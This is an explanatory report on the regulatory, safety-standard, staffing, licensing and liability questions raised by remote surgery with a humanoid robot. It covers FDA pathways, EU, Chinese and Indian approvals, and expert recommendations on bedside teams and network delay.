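An investigational device exemption lets researchers use an unapproved device on people. The Florida operation in October took place under one, according to WDBO. If the device could seriously harm patients, the FDA and the hospital's ethics board must both approve the study. The application includes the bench and animal results, and the study may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA's programme for early feasibility studies would suit the humanoid well. These studies usually begin with fewer than ten patients and allow the design to change.

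Hospitals can need an exemption even for a robot they already use every day. The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) mentions allegations that researchers were studying robotic breast removal without the required oversight. The robots had clearance for other operations but not for that one. The FDA cleared a da Vinci model for one type of breast removal in December 2025. A humanoid cleared to remove gallbladders would likewise not be cleared to repair hernias.

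Selling the robot would require a further FDA decision. FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) puts surgical robots in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Makers of class II devices usually apply for clearance by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, writes that this takes "minimal, if any, human testing", although surgical robots often need more.

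The humanoid would have trouble qualifying as equivalent to an existing device. It stands on the floor, separate from the table and any surgical cart, and relies on software to hold the pivot, which raises safety questions that a da Vinci doesn't. A device with no equivalent starts in class III, whatever its risk, and needs full premarket approval unless the FDA reclassifies it. The FDA's *Classification of the Mountable Electromechanical Surgical System for Transluminal Approaches* explains this rule and moves a new type of surgical robot down to class II, with special conditions. Virtual Incision used the same procedure for MIRA, and it is probably the most likely route for a humanoid.

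The system would also need a legal manufacturer. Unitree sells a general-purpose robot, so a company that sold it for surgery would be responsible for the whole system, including Unitree's parts. The company would need the power to refuse Unitree's software updates, because even a routine one could change how the arms move. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* lists simulated attacks and a full inventory of software components among the FDA's cybersecurity requirements, and the company would need Unitree's help to complete the inventory.

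The US restriction on foreign-made humanoids would not by itself bar the existing G1, but a surgical version with new radio equipment might need fresh authorisation.

### What has the FDA said about remote operation?

The FDA has no finished policy on telesurgery. On 24 September 2026, it listed a draft guidance on surgical robots and a workshop on remote and autonomous ones in *CDRH New* (2026). *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers delay, instrument control, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and training. Most of these are weak points of the San Diego robot.

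However, the draft does not cover remote operation. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from an insurer, reports that the FDA calls teleoperation "remote" whenever the console is outside the patient's operating room. The pig operations were local by that definition. If the team moved the console to the next room, the draft would no longer cover the system, although the FDA says some of the draft's advice may still be relevant.

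It is sensible to distinguish between a surgeon in the operating room and one in the next room, because the surgeon next door has almost no extra network delay but cannot see the patient directly or reach the table in two steps.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Lighter requirements might be reasonable for a robot on a closed hospital network, but they would be a mistake for a G1 on a public one, given how often researchers have taken control of Unitree's robots.

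The FDA's two-day workshop opened on 2 December 2026 and heard from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about benefits and risks. The agency's announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), said the aim was to deepen its own understanding. According to Medmarc, the agenda included terminology, technical questions and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. The agency therefore has plenty of experience with surgical robots but is still asking what remote operation should require.

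Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027. The agency could therefore finalize the September draft, but a separate policy on telesurgery will probably take longer. Meanwhile, a team can still apply for an exemption, as the Florida team did, and the FDA will judge its plan individually.

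### Europe, China and India

In the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark to sell a medical device. For a surgical robot, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence first. Digi.no's *Kirurg opererte pasient 240 mil unna* (2026) reported in June that a Chinese surgical robot had become the first of its kind to receive the mark and could be sold throughout the EU. The pictures come from MedBot and the headline describes an operation over 2,400 km, so the robot is almost certainly the Toumai, which Dasgupta used between London and Gibraltar. "First of its kind" presumably refers to telesurgery, because European hospitals have used the da Vinci for decades.

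The mark covers only that robot and the uses its maker declared, so it does not cover a humanoid. A European hospital could still try an unmarked humanoid in a clinical investigation, with approval from an ethics committee and the national authority.

China's regulator approved robots for ordinary surgery before it approved one for telesurgery. Rocco and colleagues report that it cleared the MP1000 for urology, gynaecology, chest and general surgery in August 2023, and that surgeons had used the Toumai remotely on more than 100 patients by early 2024. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the regulator later approved a telesurgery system, after experts had shown that such operations could be safe. A humanoid would first need approval for ordinary surgery.

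In India, the SSi Mantra was the only robot approved for telesurgery at the end of 2025, according to Rajappa and colleagues. An ethics committee approved their operation, a hernia repair, before the patient gave consent. A new device needs the national regulator's permission for a clinical investigation, normally a small pilot study followed by a larger one. India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines expressly exclude remote surgery, so a doctor can't rely on them for the other arrangements.

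### Which safety standards would apply?

The main standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, which adds to the general electrical safety rules for medical equipment. It covers robots that hold and move surgical instruments, but it was written with machines like the da Vinci in mind, which don't fall over as a humanoid can.

Standards for robots near people don't cover a legged robot beside an unconscious patient. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but its 2014 edition excludes medical devices. ISO has also been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, but it is for industrial workplaces.

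The robot would fit the surgical standard much better if its upper body were bolted to a base. If the team kept the legs, it would have to make its own case that the robot could not fall on the patient.

### Who has to be beside the patient?

Fong and colleagues give the most detailed answer. They report recommendations from a November 2025 conference of robotic surgery experts, and a jury of ten people from outside the field reviewed those recommendations. Several authors work for companies that make surgical robots, including MicroPort MedBot, Medtronic and Virtual Incision, which is a reason for caution about their conclusion that telesurgery can be safe and effective with the right safeguards. These ties are less of a worry for the staffing rules, because those rules make telesurgery harder to sell.

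| Person with the patient | Main work |
|---|---|
| Anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist | Keeps the patient asleep, breathing and stable |
| Qualified practitioner, often a surgeon | Places the trocars, assists, and can take over if trained to operate |
| Scrub nurse or technician | Prepares and passes sterile instruments |
| Circulating nurse | Fetches supplies and calls for help |

The humanoid would need a fifth person to recalibrate and move it.

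The recommendations sort operations by the risk that the team will suddenly have to open the patient to stop bleeding. A local surgeon who can do the procedure or control the bleeding should be in the room during the critical parts of a high-risk operation, and in the building and available throughout any other operation. A routine gallbladder removal would usually count as lower-risk, but the first operations with a humanoid should all count as high-risk because nobody knows how often the robot will fail.

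The hospital must also have instruments for open surgery. For high-risk operations it needs matched blood, and a smaller hospital needs an agreed way to transfer the patient. Before the first remote operation, the whole team should rehearse responding to heavy bleeding and a lost connection, and removing the robot in an emergency.

Fong and colleagues also recommend a total delay below 300 milliseconds, and ideally below 200. The humanoid would barely meet the 300-millisecond limit over a good dedicated line, and would miss it over Starlink. The network should work 99.999 per cent of the time. A three-minute break, like the one during the liver operation in Guiyang, would use up all the downtime this allows in about seven months of continuous operation.

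### A surgeon where there is no surgeon

These staffing recommendations conflict with the main promise of telesurgery, which is that one surgeon in a city could operate on patients in rural communities. Most of these communities have no general or specialist surgeon nearby (Hansen, 2021), but a hospital must have a surgeon to follow the recommendations.

The conflict is smaller for specialist operations. A general surgeon in a small town may be able to stop bleeding in the belly but not remove a cancerous prostate, and a distant specialist would then offer patients something new. The conflict is greatest for gallbladder removal, the operation that the humanoid performed. A surgeon who can open the belly and control bleeding around the liver can nearly always remove a gallbladder too, so the hospital would gain very little from the robot.

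Fong and colleagues strongly recommend having a local surgeon present, though they rate the evidence for this rule as low in quality. Nobody had to take over at the patient's end in the 50 remote operations of the Chinese phase I trial and the randomised trial, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. If the rule were relaxed and one patient in 17 needed a surgeon who wasn't there, some of those patients would die of a disease that rarely kills.

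Surgeons have done over 500 remote operations worldwide, according to Fong and colleagues, so more data may already exist. If all of them were in a public register and no local surgeon had stepped in, the limit would fall to 0.6 per cent. But those operations used purpose-built robots, and expert teams chose the patients, so a humanoid would need its own record.

The case for an exception is strongest when a patient can't be moved and will probably die without surgery. On a ship in a storm or a spacecraft far from Earth, a risky remote operation could be better than none. This argument doesn't apply to a village clinic with a road to a hospital, where remote surgery should be compared with taking the patient to the hospital by ambulance.

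Regulators and surgeons have only begun to work out what a first operation on a person would need. In July 2026 the Society for Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026) included a session on which parts of telesurgery are matters for device regulators and which concern licensing, payment or liability. An early programme listed a talk on what rural hospitals would need before agreeing to telesurgery, but no speaker for it.

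### Licences, liability and consent

The surgeon needs permission to operate remotely even if the robot is approved. In the United States, a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. An agreement among most states speeds up applications, but the doctor still needs a separate licence from each state. The patient's hospital also has to check the surgeon's qualifications, though federal telemedicine rules let it rely on checks by the surgeon's own hospital.

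The European Union takes the opposite approach. Its 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare treats telemedicine between member states as taking place where the provider is established. That works well for a video consultation but is less clear for an operation in which a surgeon in one country moves the instruments and a team in another places the trocars and applies the clips. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the law of the country whose flag it flies, so a hospital would have to check the rules for each ship.

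If the patient came to harm, the surgeon, the bedside team, the hospitals, the network company and the robot's maker could all blame one another. Fong and colleagues recommend that everyone on the surgical team share liability. This recommendation had the least support of the experts' proposals on staffing, emergencies and networks, with 76 per cent voting for it when the conference required 80 per cent for acceptance. The jury then backed it unanimously. The doubts were reasonable, because a nurse can't reasonably be held liable for a fault in a robot's software.

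China's 2018 telemedicine rules make the hospital that asks for a remote consultation legally responsible for it, and make both hospitals share responsibility for a remote diagnosis. They don't deal with surgery in the same way. In the European Union, new product liability rules will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and will treat software as a product, which should make it easier for a patient to claim against the company behind a faulty control program.

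Fong and colleagues recommend that, whatever the law says, the team agree on everyone's responsibilities and explain them to the patient before the day of surgery. American research rules also require researchers to describe the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and to say whether they will pay for treatment if the study injures the patient. An honest consent form for surgery with the humanoid would say that surgeons had used the robot on very few people, that it might stop or need moving during the operation, and that the patient could have the gallbladder removed by ordinary keyhole surgery that week.
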